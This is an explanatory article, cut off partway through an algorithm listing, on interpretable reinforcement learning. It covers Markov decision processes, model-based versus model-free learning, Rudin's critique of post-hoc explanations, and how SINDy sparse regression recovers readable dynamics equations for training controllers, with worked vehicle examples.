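# Interpretable Reinforcement Learning: Sparse Dynamics Models, Readable Policies and Model-Based Explanations

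## What is there to interpret in a reinforcement learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward over time. Such agents have beaten people at board games and drone racing, and engineers have used them to control the plasma in a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor. In most of these systems, a neural network chooses the actions. *SINDy-RL* (Zolman, Fasel and colleagues, 2024) lists three drawbacks of these networks: they need millions of interactions with their environment to train, they can be too big for a small onboard computer, and people can't read them, which makes them hard to trust where a failure would be costly. Interpretable reinforcement learning tries to put some or all of the agent into a form a person can follow, such as a short equation, a small decision tree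 or a few lines of code.

### The loop

At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then returns a number, the reward, and moves to a new state. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, illustrate this with a system for managing type 1 diabetes. The state consists of glucose readings, diet, exercise and weight. The action is a dose of insulin, and the reward is positive while blood sugar stays in a healthy range and negative otherwise. The policy, written π, is the rule that maps the agent's observations to its actions. It may return a single action for each state or a probability for each possible action.

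The usual mathematical frame is the Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function (how likely each next state is, given the current state and action), a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The value of a state x under a policy π is the reward that the agent can expect to collect from there on:

$$V_\pi(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_k \;\middle|\; x_0 = x\right]$$

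Here r_k is the reward k steps from now, the sum is the discounted return, and the expectation averages over any chance in the environment or the policy. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 0.37 of the same reward now. Learning is the search for a policy whose value is as high as possible. (Control engineers write x and u for state and action where computer scientists write s and a.)

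A vehicle with one number for its state and one for its action is about the smallest useful example. Its speed is v, its throttle is u, and it obeys

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = -0.5\,v + 2\,u$$

In this vehicle's dynamics, drag reduces the speed at a rate equal to half its current value, and each unit of throttle increases it at a rate of two. If the task is to hold a speed of 1, a suitable reward is highest at that speed and falls as the speed moves away from it in either direction. A policy is any rule that sets the throttle based on the speed. A sensible policy opens the throttle when the vehicle is too slow and eases it when the vehicle is too fast.

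### Learning with and without a model

An agent can learn the task without ever representing that equation. Q-learning, the classic model-free method, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s. After each real transition to a new state s′ with reward r, it nudges the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right)$$

where α is a step size. The agent then picks the action with the highest estimate. Nothing in this procedure predicts what the environment will do next. It is cheap to compute and, in the judgement of Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning*, extremely wasteful with data.

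Model-based methods also fit a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. They often fit a model of the reward too. These models can be used for planning. *A Brief Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) repeats a broad textbook definition of planning as any method that uses a model to produce or improve a policy. In control, the word usually has a narrower sense. The standard case is model predictive control, which searches for a good sequence of actions inside the model, carries out the beginning of it, observes the resulting state, and plans again. Replanning reduces the harm from model errors but doesn't eliminate it.

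The other common use is to let the agent practise inside the model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture of 1990, which does this after every real step. It first updates the Q estimates and the learned model from the observed transition, then makes K further Q updates on transitions the model generates, starting from states and actions the agent has already tried. Modern Dyna-style training alternates in longer phases between fitting a surrogate of the environment and training a policy inside it.

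All this is meant to improve sample efficiency, so that the agent needs fewer interactions with the full environment (the real system or a computationally demanding simulator) to reach a given level of reward. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore report an early comparison on a maze of 3,277 cells. Q-learning needed 531,000 steps and as many updates to find the best route, while Dyna needed 62,000 steps but about 3.1 million updates. Prioritized sweeping, a variant that concentrates its updates on states whose values are likely to change, needed 28,000 steps and about a million updates. Whether saving steps justifies the extra computation depends on the cost of a step, which is almost nothing in a computer maze but high on an aircraft.

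The saving is less dependable with neural networks. Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), a widely used Dyna-style algorithm, fits an ensemble of networks to the dynamics and reward, generates short synthetic rollouts from states the agent has visited, and uses them to train a model-free learner, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC). Without the synthetic data MBPO is SAC, so comparing the two isolates what the model contributes. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2024) compared them on six tasks from OpenAI Gym and fifteen from the DeepMind Control Suite, two collections of simulated control tasks that share a physics engine. MBPO beat SAC in Gym but generally did worse than SAC in the DeepMind suite, where on six tasks it never improved on a randomly initialised policy.

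They called the gap fundamental, but their follow-up, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025), overturns much of that verdict. It traces the collapse to two choices in how MBPO trains its networks. First, each network predicts the next state and the reward together without rescaling them, so the state outweighs the reward in training and the predicted rewards cluster near zero. Second, each network predicts the change in state instead of the next state itself, which inflated the model's uncertainty on these tasks. With both choices reversed, MBPO beat SAC on five of seven tasks where it had previously failed.

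Planning has also had recent successes on the DeepMind suite. Evers, Meo and colleagues (2026) report in *EfficientTDMPC* that their planner reaches the final score of an earlier one, BMPC, with 57% fewer environment steps across that suite and a set of humanoid tasks. However, this result compares two model-based methods, and the distinction between model-based and model-free learning is becoming less clear. *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (2026) presents DR.Q, a Q-learning method with model-based representations, and reports that it matches or beats strong baselines of both kinds. To judge a claim that a readable model "saves samples", one therefore has to check what the model was compared with.

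### What an engineer could read

Zolman and colleagues name the dynamics, the reward and the policy as objects that one might write in readable form. Agents that plan with neural world models add a fourth, the latent state.

A readable dynamics model shows how the system responds. From the vehicle's equation, an engineer can work out by hand that holding speed 1 takes a quarter unit of throttle, and that with one full unit the speed would level off at 4. If a learned equation had a plus sign in front of the drag term, anyone who has driven a car could tell it was wrong. Even an unreadable dynamics model can help explain an agent's behavior, because people can use it to predict what would follow from a different action. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) collects several methods that do this.

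The reward tells an engineer what the agent is after, including what its designer forgot. A reward for the vehicle that mentions only speed is indifferent to how the throttle moves. A policy that slams the throttle open and shut many times a second would keep the speed close to 1 and collect nearly full marks. Where the reward is a sum of meaningful terms, say comfort plus accuracy, the Q estimates split along the same lines, and Milani and colleagues describe charts that use this split to show which term favoured which action. Sometimes the agent's sensors don't suffice to compute the reward at all. Then it too becomes a learned model that can go wrong, as MBPO's did. (Spotting that fault took no readable model, only a comparison of predicted with true rewards. A formula with every coefficient near zero would have been hard to miss, though.)

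A readable policy shows what the agent will do, and it is more useful alongside readable dynamics. Suppose the vehicle's agent had learned to set the throttle to 1 − v, a reasonable-sounding rule that gives more throttle at lower speeds. Substituting it into the dynamics gives dv/dt = 2 − 2.5v, so the speed settles at 0.8, permanently short of the target. An engineer can find this fault with two lines of algebra before the vehicle moves, but would probably have had to drive the vehicle to find it in a neural policy that behaved identically.

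The latent state is harder to interpret. In the planner that Evers and colleagues start from, an encoder compresses the observation into an internal vector, a dynamics network predicts the next vector, and other networks predict rewards and values from it. No entry of the vector has an assigned meaning. If the vehicle's agent saw only camera images, an engineer would want to know whether the vector contains the speed, and where. In these planners, the reward and value networks are also trained on the vectors that the dynamics network predicts, so they learn to compensate for its errors. Someone who examined only the dynamics network could find an error that the rest of the agent already compensates for, or miss that the parts only work together.

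### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

People try to make an agent understandable in two ways. One is to use an interpretable model, which a person can read and follow directly. The other is to provide a post-hoc explanation, a separate account of a model that remains unreadable, such as a heat map over the input image, a sentence in English, or a simpler model that imitates the original.

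Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the best-known case against relying on post-hoc explanations. She argues that such an explanation cannot be completely faithful to the original model, because if it were, it could replace the model. So it must be wrong somewhere, and the user typically doesn't know where. The problem looks worse for an agent that acts in sequence. If an explanation agrees with the agent on 90% of decisions and the disagreements are independent, it will match ten decisions in a row only about 35% of the time.

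Rudin argues that even agreement isn't enough, since two models can give the same answers for different reasons. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's outputs, found that the simple model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on things that correlate with race, such as age and criminal history. Heat maps have a related weakness, because they show which parts of the input a network uses but not how it uses them. *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) cites work in which such maps were particularly misleading about the decisions of reinforcement learning agents.

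The same model can serve as an interpretable policy or as an explanation of another policy. Suppose someone distills a neural policy by fitting a small tree to imitate it. If the tree then drives the vehicle, it is an interpretable policy, and its imperfect imitation matters only insofar as it reduces reward. If the network keeps driving and the tree is used only to explain it, all of Rudin's objections apply. Milani and colleagues likewise note that explanations from such surrogates describe the approximation and leave the original policy as opaque as before.

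Rudin and colleagues conclude that people should prefer interpretable models to explained black boxes for high-stakes decisions wherever possible. They exempt cases where little is at stake or where a human can check the result afterwards. They also don't promise that people will trust interpretable models. A reader may well look at the formula and decide not to trust the model, and Rudin and colleagues count this as a benefit.

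Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between readability and performance a myth. If she is right, following that conclusion would not make performance much worse. She reports that, in a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought significant gains. The theoretical argument is that many problems have a large set of almost equally accurate models, and a large set is likely to contain a simple one.

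I think the argument about faithfulness applies fully to reinforcement learning, as it does to any model. The argument about performance is weaker here. Most of Rudin's evidence comes from prediction on tables of meaningful measurements, and the 2021 survey says that its authors know of no general, well-performing interpretable method for deep reinforcement learning. It gives reasons to expect difficulty: rewards arrive late, actions change which states come next, and the agent has to gather its own data. Still, physical control may be one of the easier areas in which to try interpretable methods, because speeds and joint angles are meaningful measurements in a way that pixels are not.

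### No agreed measure

Researchers lack an agreed way to show that one policy is more interpretable than another. Kohler and colleagues, who founded a workshop on interpretable policies, call the lack of definitions and of a common paradigm the field's biggest challenge. General machine learning has some candidate measures, such as simulatability (how long a person needs to compute the model's output by hand) and user studies. As of 2024, Kohler and colleagues knew of no similar work specific to reinforcement learning, and they noted a lack of tools for comparing different kinds of readable policies. A policy's size is only a rough proxy for its interpretability. A tree that imitates a neural policy may need so many nodes that nobody can follow it, even though each node is easy to understand.

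Rudin and colleagues say that interpretability depends on the domain, and that a complete list of interpretability measures would be as futile as a complete list of performance measures. They may be right about machine learning as a whole, but that doesn't help two researchers who work on the same control task and disagree about what counts as interpretable. The number of papers in the field also depends on the definition. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and finds no consensus on how to classify them. It lists 54 that learn an understandable policy directly and 34 that fit a readable surrogate, but eight of the 54 are hierarchical methods that did not focus on interpretability.

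Readable inputs matter too. Kohler and colleagues insist that a policy use inputs that mean something to people. For a video game, these are objects and their positions, since even a short rule over raw pixels explains nothing. The vehicle's only input is its speed, which people already understand. But one engineer could write its policy as a formula with two terms and another as a tree with four branches, and the field has no accepted way to decide which is easier to read.

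## How does sparse identification turn data into equations?

*Discovering governing equations from data* (Brunton, Proctor and Kutz, 2015) proposed sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics (SINDy), a method for fitting a readable equation to data. An engineer who has a log of the vehicle's speeds and throttle settings, but no equation for its motion, lists terms that might belong in the equation. A regression then picks out a few of them and estimates their coefficients. A neural network fitted to the same log would also give a dynamics model, but nobody could read it. SINDy relies on the observation that the equations of many physical systems contain only a few terms.

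### The regression

The measurements go into a data matrix X, with one row for each moment and one column for each measured quantity. A second matrix, Y, holds what the model should predict, which for now is the rate of change at each of those moments. The engineer chooses a library of d candidate functions, such as polynomials and sines, and evaluates each one on every row of X. This gives a matrix Θ(X) with d columns, and SINDy models Y as a weighted sum of them:

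$$\mathbf{Y} = \Theta(\mathbf{X})\,\Xi$$

The matrix Ξ contains the coefficients, with one column for each equation. All the nonlinearity is in the library, which a computer can evaluate before fitting. The unknown coefficients only multiply the library's columns, so linear regression can find them even if the equation contains cubes or sines.

Suppose the vehicle's log has four samples of speed and throttle, (v, u) = (−1, −1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (1, 1), where a negative speed means reversing. The true accelerations are −1.5, 2.5, −2.5 and 1.5, but a noisy sensor reads −1.40, 2.44, −2.48 and 1.52. With the library {v, u, v²}, the regression is

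$$\begin{pmatrix}-1.40\\2.44\\-2.48\\1.52\end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix}-1&-1&1\\-1&1&1\\1&-1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\xi_v\\ \xi_u\\ \xi_{v^2}\end{pmatrix}$$

The choice of library matters a great deal because SINDy can only approximate a missing term with the terms it has. Fasel, Kutz and colleagues (2021), in *Ensemble-SINDy*, recommend starting with low-order polynomials and enlarging the library until the models become sparse and accurate. The choice of measured quantities also matters. Li, Larrañaga and colleagues (2026), in *An Introduction to Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics for Engineering Applications*, give the example of a pendulum filmed by a camera. The pendulum's angle obeys an equation with a single sine term, but its recorded horizontal and vertical positions do not, so Li and colleagues advise converting the positions to the angle first.

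### Why not simply count the terms?

Ordinary least squares almost always gives every library term a non-zero coefficient, because each term can absorb a little noise. To get a short equation, SINDy adds a penalty for length:

$$\Xi = \arg\min_{\hat{\Xi}} \; \lVert \mathbf{Y} - \Theta(\mathbf{X})\hat{\Xi} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \hat{\Xi} \rVert_0$$

The last factor, the L⁰ "norm", is the number of non-zero coefficients, and λ sets the price of each.

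This objective matches the engineer's goal exactly, but it is hard to optimise. Each nonzero coefficient adds 1 to the count, whatever its size, so the count's slope gives an optimiser no guidance. The sure way to find the minimum is to fit every subset of the library, and a library of d terms has 2^d subsets. The vehicle needs eight fits. A standard test case for SINDy is the Lorenz system, a chaotic model of atmospheric convection with three variables and seven terms in total. Polynomials up to fifth order in three variables make a library of 56 terms, which has about 7 × 10¹⁶ subsets. At a billion fits per second, fitting them all would take more than two years for each equation.

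One alternative is the LASSO, a standard statistical method that penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values instead of the number of nonzero coefficients. This makes the problem convex, so an optimiser can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. But the penalty also shrinks the coefficients that remain. In the vehicle's regression, the smallest LASSO penalty that removes v² moves each of the other coefficients 0.02 closer to zero. Brunton and colleagues also warn that the LASSO can be slow on very large datasets.

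### Sequentially thresholded least squares

Their alternative needs little more than a least-squares routine:

1. Fit all the library terms by ordinary least squares.
2. Set every coefficient whose absolute value is below a threshold to zero.
3. Refit the remaining terms by least squares.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no more terms drop out.

The vehicle's fit takes a few lines by hand. Its three library columns are orthogonal: multiply any two of them entry by entry, add up the products, and the result is zero. Each coefficient is therefore the product of its own column with the accelerations, divided by the column's squared length, which is 4:

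$$\xi_v = \frac{1.40 - 2.44 - 2.48 + 1.52}{4} = -0.50$$

$$\xi_u = \frac{1.40 + 2.44 + 2.48 + 1.52}{4} = 1.96$$

$$\xi_{v^2} = \frac{-1.40 + 2.44 - 2.48 + 1.52}{4} = 0.02$$

A threshold of 0.1 removes v². Because the columns are orthogonal, the refit leaves the other two coefficients as they were, and the result is

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = -0.50\,v + 1.96\,u$$

Dropping v² raises the sum of squared errors only from 0.0064 to 0.0080. The learned equation gives a top speed of 3.92 at full throttle, compared with the true value of 4.

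A threshold of 0.6 would have removed drag as well, and a threshold of 0.01 would have kept the spurious v². The units matter just as much. If the log recorded throttle in percent, the throttle coefficient would be 0.0196, below the 0.02 on v², and no threshold could drop v² while keeping the throttle. Li and colleagues therefore advise rescaling the library columns to similar sizes before fitting.

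Library columns are rarely orthogonal in real data, so refitting after each cut changes the coefficients of the remaining terms. Zhang and Schaeffer (2018), in *On the Convergence of the SINDy Algorithm*, construct a noisy problem with ten candidate terms, where the true coefficients are 1 for the first three and 0 for the rest. The initial least-squares fit gives the first term 0.88 and two of the false terms −1.60 and −1.82, so no single cut could separate the true terms from the false ones. With a threshold of 0.7, six terms survive the first cut. The refit then moves the three true coefficients to 1.06, 1.08 and 0.96 and the three false ones to within 0.1 of zero, and the next cut removes the false terms.

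Refitting can also make the algorithm drop terms it should keep. In another example from Zhang and Schaeffer, the data have no noise and the true coefficients are 10, 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. A threshold of 0.802 should remove only the last term. But removing it changes the refitted values of the others, and the fourth coefficient falls to 0.73. Removing the fourth term pushes the third below the threshold, and removing the third does the same to the second. After four passes only the first term is left, although three of the four lost terms had true coefficients above the threshold. Zhang and Schaeffer use this example to show how many passes the algorithm can need, but it also shows that setting a threshold close to a true coefficient can eliminate several terms.

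They also prove that the procedure always stops. A term that has dropped out never returns, so each pass either removes a term or is the last, and a library of d terms needs at most d passes. If the library columns are linearly independent, the procedure ends at a local minimum of the penalised objective (with the matrix scaled suitably and the squared threshold as the penalty per term). The algorithm would also stop at the global minimum, but it isn't guaranteed to reach it. It does in the vehicle's case, because the columns are orthogonal and each term's contribution to the error is therefore separate from the others'.

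### The ridge variant and the choice of threshold

When two library columns are nearly proportional, least squares can give them huge coefficients of opposite sign that almost cancel. A little noise then changes both drastically. The ridge variant discourages such pairs by adding a second penalty, proportional to the sum of squared coefficients, to every least-squares fit. Fasel and colleagues note that researchers introduced it for partial differential equations, where the columns are often highly correlated and the plain version tends to do poorly. Zolman and colleagues use it in SINDy-RL. Zhang and Schaeffer's results also hold for the ridge variant, without requiring the columns to be independent. However, the added penalty shrinks the coefficients somewhat. With a ridge weight of 1, the vehicle's coefficients would be −0.40 and 1.57, which is worse than without the ridge penalty because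 these columns were uncorrelated to begin with.

To choose the threshold, Brunton and colleagues suggest fitting models at many thresholds, testing them on held-out data, and plotting accuracy against the number of terms. The curve often has an elbow, beyond which extra terms barely help. *WSINDy for Model Predictive Control with Applications to Fusion, Drones, and Chaos* (López, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice by trying 100 thresholds between 0.0001 and 1. It selects the model with the lowest sum of two fractions: how far its predictions move from those of the full least-squares fit, and what share of the library it keeps.

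A rule like this still depends on a judgement about how much a term is worth. In the vehicle's three-term library, each term kept adds a third of a point to the score, and the lowest score is preferred. The model with drag and throttle would score 0.68 and throttle alone would score 0.58, so drag would be dropped. In a library of 20 terms, with the other coefficients near zero, each term would add only 0.05. The same two models would then score 0.11 and 0.30, so drag would stay.

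### Where do the derivatives come from?

The vehicle's log contained accelerations, but most logs contain only the state, so the engineer has to estimate its rate of change. The simplest estimate, the central difference, subtracts the previous reading from the next one and divides by the time between them. This amplifies noise. If a speedometer has a typical error of 0.01 and takes a reading every 0.01 seconds, the acceleration estimates have a typical error of about 0.7, compared with true accelerations between 1.5 and 2.5 in the example. Longer intervals reduce this error but blur fast changes.

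The method can tolerate some of this error. Zhang and Schaeffer simulated the Lorenz system for 10 time units at intervals of 0.025, added noise to the states and took central differences. With a fifth-order library and a threshold of 0.8, the algorithm found exactly the right terms at both noise levels they report. The coefficients were off by 2.8% overall at a noise variance of 0.1 and by 3.3% at 0.5. Because the error barely grew with five times the variance, much of it probably comes from the coarse time step. However, one coefficient with a true value of −1 came out as −0.85, close to the magnitude of 0.8 below which the algorithm drops a term.

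For noisier data, Brunton and colleagues use total-variation regularisation, which looks for a derivative that fits the readings without wiggling more than it has to. The weak form of SINDy avoids differentiating the data altogether. It multiplies both sides of the equation by a smooth test function φ(t) that is zero at both ends of a short time window, and integrates. Integration by parts then moves the derivative from the speed to φ, whose derivative is known exactly. For the vehicle this gives

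$$-\int \dot{\phi}\,v\,dt = \xi_v \int \phi\,v\,dt + \xi_u \int \phi\,u\,dt + \xi_{v^2}\int \phi\,v^2\,dt$$

Each window position gives one row of a new regression with the same unknown coefficients, and thresholding works as before. The integrals average over many readings, so much of the noise cancels. López and colleagues tested the weak form in simulated control of a plasma boundary, a drone, the Lorenz system and an F-8 aircraft. They report that, with noisy data, it gave lower tracking errors than a linear model, a neural network or standard SINDy with control inputs.

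A third option is to predict the next state instead of the rate of change. Y then holds the state one time step later, so there is no derivative to estimate. The journal version of SINDy-RL, *SINDy-RL for interpretable and efficient model-based reinforcement learning* (Zolman, Lagemann and colleagues, 2025), fits discrete-time models of this kind because they are easy to use in an environment that also moves in steps. A continuous-time model would need numerical integration to produce each new state.

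Discrete-time models are harder to read. If the vehicle holds its throttle constant for steps of 0.1 seconds, its exact discrete equation is

$$v_{k+1} = 0.951\,v_k + 0.195\,u_k$$

A reader can still recover the drag rate of 0.5, but only if they know the time step. With steps of 0.01 seconds, the throttle coefficient falls to 0.02, and a threshold of 0.1 would delete the throttle term. In nonlinear systems, a short differential equation also may not have a short discrete version. The equation dv/dt = −v² has one term, but its exact solution over a step Δt is v/(1 + vΔt), which no finite polynomial library contains. For small steps, a polynomial can approximate this solution closely, which may be enough for a controller.

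### Control inputs and the trouble with feedback

The first version of SINDy was mainly for systems without external inputs. Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2016), in *Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics with Control (SINDYc)*, extended it to systems with control inputs. The library becomes Θ(X, U), whose columns also include functions of the input and products of state and input, and the regression stays the same. They tested SINDYc on a simulated predator–prey system in which an external input adds to the prey population. Standard SINDy, which had no access to the input, produced an unstable model. SINDYc recovered the equations to machine precision from noise-free data.

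When an agent chooses its actions based on the state, sparse identification may not be able to separate the effect of the actions from the effect of the state, a problem that random inputs avoid. Suppose the whole log comes from the earlier policy u = 1 − v, under which dv/dt = 2 − 2.5v, and the library is {1, v, u}. The true equation, dv/dt = −0.5v + 2u, fits the log perfectly, but so does dv/dt = 2 − 2.5v, in which the throttle has no effect. Both equations have two terms, so the sparsity penalty doesn't favor either one. An agent trained in the second model would learn nothing about how to use the throttle.

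Brunton and colleagues address this by disturbing the input, either with random noise or with an occasional large kick, so that the state no longer fully determines it. They ran the Lorenz system under feedback control with added noise, trained the model on 20 time units of data, and then switched to a fast sine-wave input that was not in the training data. The model still predicted the response correctly. Many reinforcement learning algorithms already provide this kind of disturbance because they choose actions partly at random to explore. As a policy's actions become more predictable during training, its data becomes less informative about their effects.

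### Compared with genetic search

SINDy is a restricted form of symbolic regression, the task of finding a formula that fits data. Many symbolic regression programs use genetic search, which builds formulas from basic operations, tests them on the data, and modifies and recombines the better ones over many generations. Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson used this approach to recover differential equations from measurements, work that Brunton and colleagues call a seminal breakthrough.

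Genetic search can express far more than SINDy because it can nest functions, divide one expression by another, or find a term such as sin(3.7v). SINDy can fit the number in front of a sine but not the number inside it, because that would make the regression nonlinear, so the engineer would have to put sin(3.7v) in the library beforehand. The drawback of genetic search, according to Zolman and colleagues, is that the space of formulas is vast and the search has to propose and test many generations of them without gradients to guide it. Brunton and colleagues add that genetic search scales poorly to large systems and may overfit unless it also penalises complexity.

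Speed matters especially in Dyna-style training, which refits the model every time the agent collects new data. A few least-squares fits are fast enough to repeat dozens of times. Genetic search makes more sense when an engineer needs only one equation, can wait for it, and doesn't know which functions to expect.

### Ensembles

An engineer can't tell from a single fit how much to trust it. Fasel and colleagues' ensemble version of SINDy fits many models to resampled copies of the data. Each copy has as many rows as the original, drawn with replacement, so some rows appear several times and others not at all. In a large dataset, each copy contains about 63% of the original rows. The final model uses the mean or median of each coefficient across the ensemble, and the median is less sensitive to a few outlying fits. A term's inclusion probability is the share of models in which it survives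 thresholding, and the final model leaves out terms whose probability is too low.

The vehicle's four samples are enough for a miniature version. To keep the arithmetic short, each model here leaves out one sample instead of drawing at random:

| Sample left out (v, u) | Coefficients of v, u and v² | Coefficients of v and u after removing v² |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | −0.46, 2.00, −0.02 | −0.47, 1.99 |
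| (−1, 1) | −0.54, 2.00, 0.06 | −0.51, 1.97 |
| (1, −1) | −0.46, 1.92, 0.06 | −0.49, 1.95 |
| (1, 1) | −0.54, 1.92, −0.02 | −0.53, 1.93 |

With a threshold of 0.1, v² drops out of all four models. At 0.05, it would remain in two, giving it an inclusion probability of 50%. Fasel and colleagues required 60% in their Lorenz tests, so it would still be dropped. The medians of the refitted coefficients are −0.50 and 1.96, the same as in the single fit.

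The method can also resample the library, giving each model a random subset of the terms (60% of them in the Lorenz tests). Smaller libraries make each fit faster, and a first round of library resampling can discard unpromising terms before a second round resamples the data. Fasel and colleagues applied the two rounds to records of lynx and hare pelts from 1900 to 1920, with just 21 yearly values per species. The ensemble produced equations with the form of the Lotka–Volterra equations, the textbook model of predators and prey. It took seconds, while an earlier Bayesian method had needed hours for similar results. The equations match the model ecologists would expect, but nobody knows the true equations for the lynx and hares of Hudson Bay.

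Ensembles also helped the weak form in Fasel and colleagues' tests on five simulated partial differential equations, letting it tolerate 2.3 times as much noise on average. On López and colleagues' control problems, neither the single weak-form model nor the ensemble was consistently better, and the ensemble was slower. Ensembles seem to help more when a single fit does poorly.

Voting on terms one at a time can drop an effect that every model in the ensemble contains. If three library terms are near-substitutes and each appears in a different third of the models, the median coefficient of each is zero, so the final equation includes none of them.

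### The variance of a prediction

The spread of the coefficients also shows how uncertain the model is at any particular state. For one output, the prediction at x is y(x) = Θ(x)ξ, where Θ(x) is the row of library values at x and ξ is the column of coefficients. Treat ξ as random, with mean ξ̄. Since x is fixed, so is Θ(x), and the prediction differs from its own mean by Θ(x)(ξ − ξ̄). This is a single number, so its square equals the number times its own transpose:

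$$\Theta(x)\,(\xi-\bar{\xi})(\xi-\bar{\xi})^T\,\Theta(x)^T$$

Averaging over ξ affects only the middle part, whose average is the covariance matrix of the coefficients. Zolman and colleagues use the result to measure uncertainty in SINDy-RL:

$$\mathrm{Var}[y(x)] = \Theta(x)\,\mathrm{Cov}(\xi)\,\Theta(x)^T$$

The derivation needs no assumption about the shape of the coefficients' distribution, only that the model is linear in them. In practice, the ensemble supplies an estimate of the covariance. After that, the variance at any state costs one small matrix product, whereas an ensemble of neural networks has to run every member at every state. For a model with several outputs, Zolman and colleagues add up the variances. (The total depends on the units, so a quantity with large numerical values can dominate it.)

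In the vehicle's miniature ensemble, both coefficients have a variance of 0.0005 and their covariance is 0.0004. The formula becomes

$$\mathrm{Var} = 0.0005\,v^2 + 0.0008\,vu + 0.0005\,u^2$$

The standard deviation is 0.04 at (1, 1), one of the measured points. It rises to 0.11 at (4, 1), the true top speed at full throttle, because no sample came from near that speed.

An agent can use this disagreement to decide where to collect data next. In each round of a test on the Lorenz system, Fasel and colleagues drew 200 random starting points, computed how much the ensemble's one-step predictions differed at each, and sampled the real system where they differed most. This method found the correct equations more often than ordinary ensemble SINDy with the same amount of data. But disagreement reveals only the errors that the models don't share. If the vehicle's drag rose steeply at high speed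 and the library had no term for it, all four models could make nearly the same prediction at speed 4 and all be wrong.

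## How many samples does a sparse model save when it trains a controller?

A sparse model can control a machine without reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues describe how to use a SINDy model with control inputs for model predictive control. Kaiser, Kutz and Brunton tried this in 2018 with little training data. *Dyna-Style Reinforcement Learning Modeling and Control of Non-linear Dynamics* (Abdelsalam, Gamal and El-Badawy, 2025) reports that Kaiser's team compared SINDy with neural networks and with dynamic mode decomposition, a linear method, and that SINDy gave the most accurate models from the least data.

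Model predictive control has to evaluate its model many times before every action. Reinforcement learning does most of its computing beforehand and produces a policy that needs little computation to run, but training takes far more experience. A short equation should reduce the experience needed because it has few coefficients to estimate. Two noise-free samples can determine the vehicle's two coefficients if the engineer already knows which terms belong. In *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Dynamical Systems with Non-Gaussian Noise*, Maran, Tedeschi and colleagues prove bounds on the reward an agent gives up while it learns sparse dynamics. We need experiments to measure how much experience a sparse model still saves when it has to train a policy.

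### One short rollout

In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with SINDy*, Arora, da Silva and Moss (2022) trained agents on four classic control tasks in simulation. In Cart Pole and Inverted Pendulum, the agent keeps a pole upright on a cart. In Pendulum Swing Up, it swings a hanging pendulum to the top, and in Mountain Car, it rocks an underpowered car out of a valley. For each task, they ran the full environment once for a few dozen steps under a random or hand-made policy, fitted equations to the data, and trained an SAC agent using those equations as the simulator. They call the method Dyna-style, but they never refitted the model.

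| Task | Real steps used for the fit | Non-zero coefficients (out of) | Speed-up over MBPO | Speed-up over SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 30 | about 70 (164) | no figure | 5× |
| Mountain Car | 50 or 100 | 7 (50) | 200× | 500× |
| Pendulum Swing Up | 20 | 10 (99) | 40× | 60× |
| Inverted Pendulum | 30 | 50 (164) | 4–100× | 15–375× |

The neural model in MBPO had 613,036 parameters. For Mountain Car, the paper's table lists a rollout of 50 steps, which matches the summary's "at most 50 time steps", but the text gives 100. Both ranges for the Inverted Pendulum span a factor of 25, perhaps because some runs needed one more episode in the full environment to fine-tune the policy and others needed none. Cart Pole needed two of these extra episodes.

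These datasets are very small. Cart Pole has four state variables and 164 possible coefficients, or 41 candidate terms per equation, but the rollout supplied only 30 samples. With fewer samples than terms, ordinary least squares would have infinitely many perfect fits. Arora and colleagues used ridge regression, which gives a single solution, followed by thresholding. They report that SINDy recovered the equations of Mountain Car and Pendulum Swing Up to four decimal places. The equations for the other two tasks were approximations that assume a nearly upright pole.

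Some of the saving came from what Arora and colleagues already knew about the systems. Their Mountain Car library contained sines and cosines of x, 2x and 3x, and the simulator computes the pull of gravity from the cosine of 3x. With a library that stopped at 2x, SINDy could only have approximated that term. For Cart Pole, they simplified the known equations by hand and chose a polynomial library to match. They also gave the agent the reward function, which MBPO normally has to learn. It is fair to use such knowledge, but the speed-ups don't carry over to engineers who lack it.

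A single early rollout also has to visit the states that matter later. That is easy when the pole starts upright and the episode ends if it falls. In harder tasks, the agent reaches the important states only after it has learned something, and the model then has to be refitted with data from those states.

### The SINDy-RL loop

SINDy-RL builds this refitting into its training. The journal version by Zolman and colleagues gives the algorithm, which takes as inputs the full environment, a library, a default policy, a learning algorithm and three counts. It runs as follows:

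1. Run the default policy in the full environment for N_off steps and store the transitions. The default can be random input or an untrained network.
2. Fit an ensemble of sparse models to the store, and wrap them as a surrogate environment with the same inputs and outputs as the real one.
3. Create a neural policy with random weights.
4. Train the policy for n_batch updates, entirely inside the surrogate.
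5. Run the new policy in the full environment for N_collect steps, which both tests it and yields new data.
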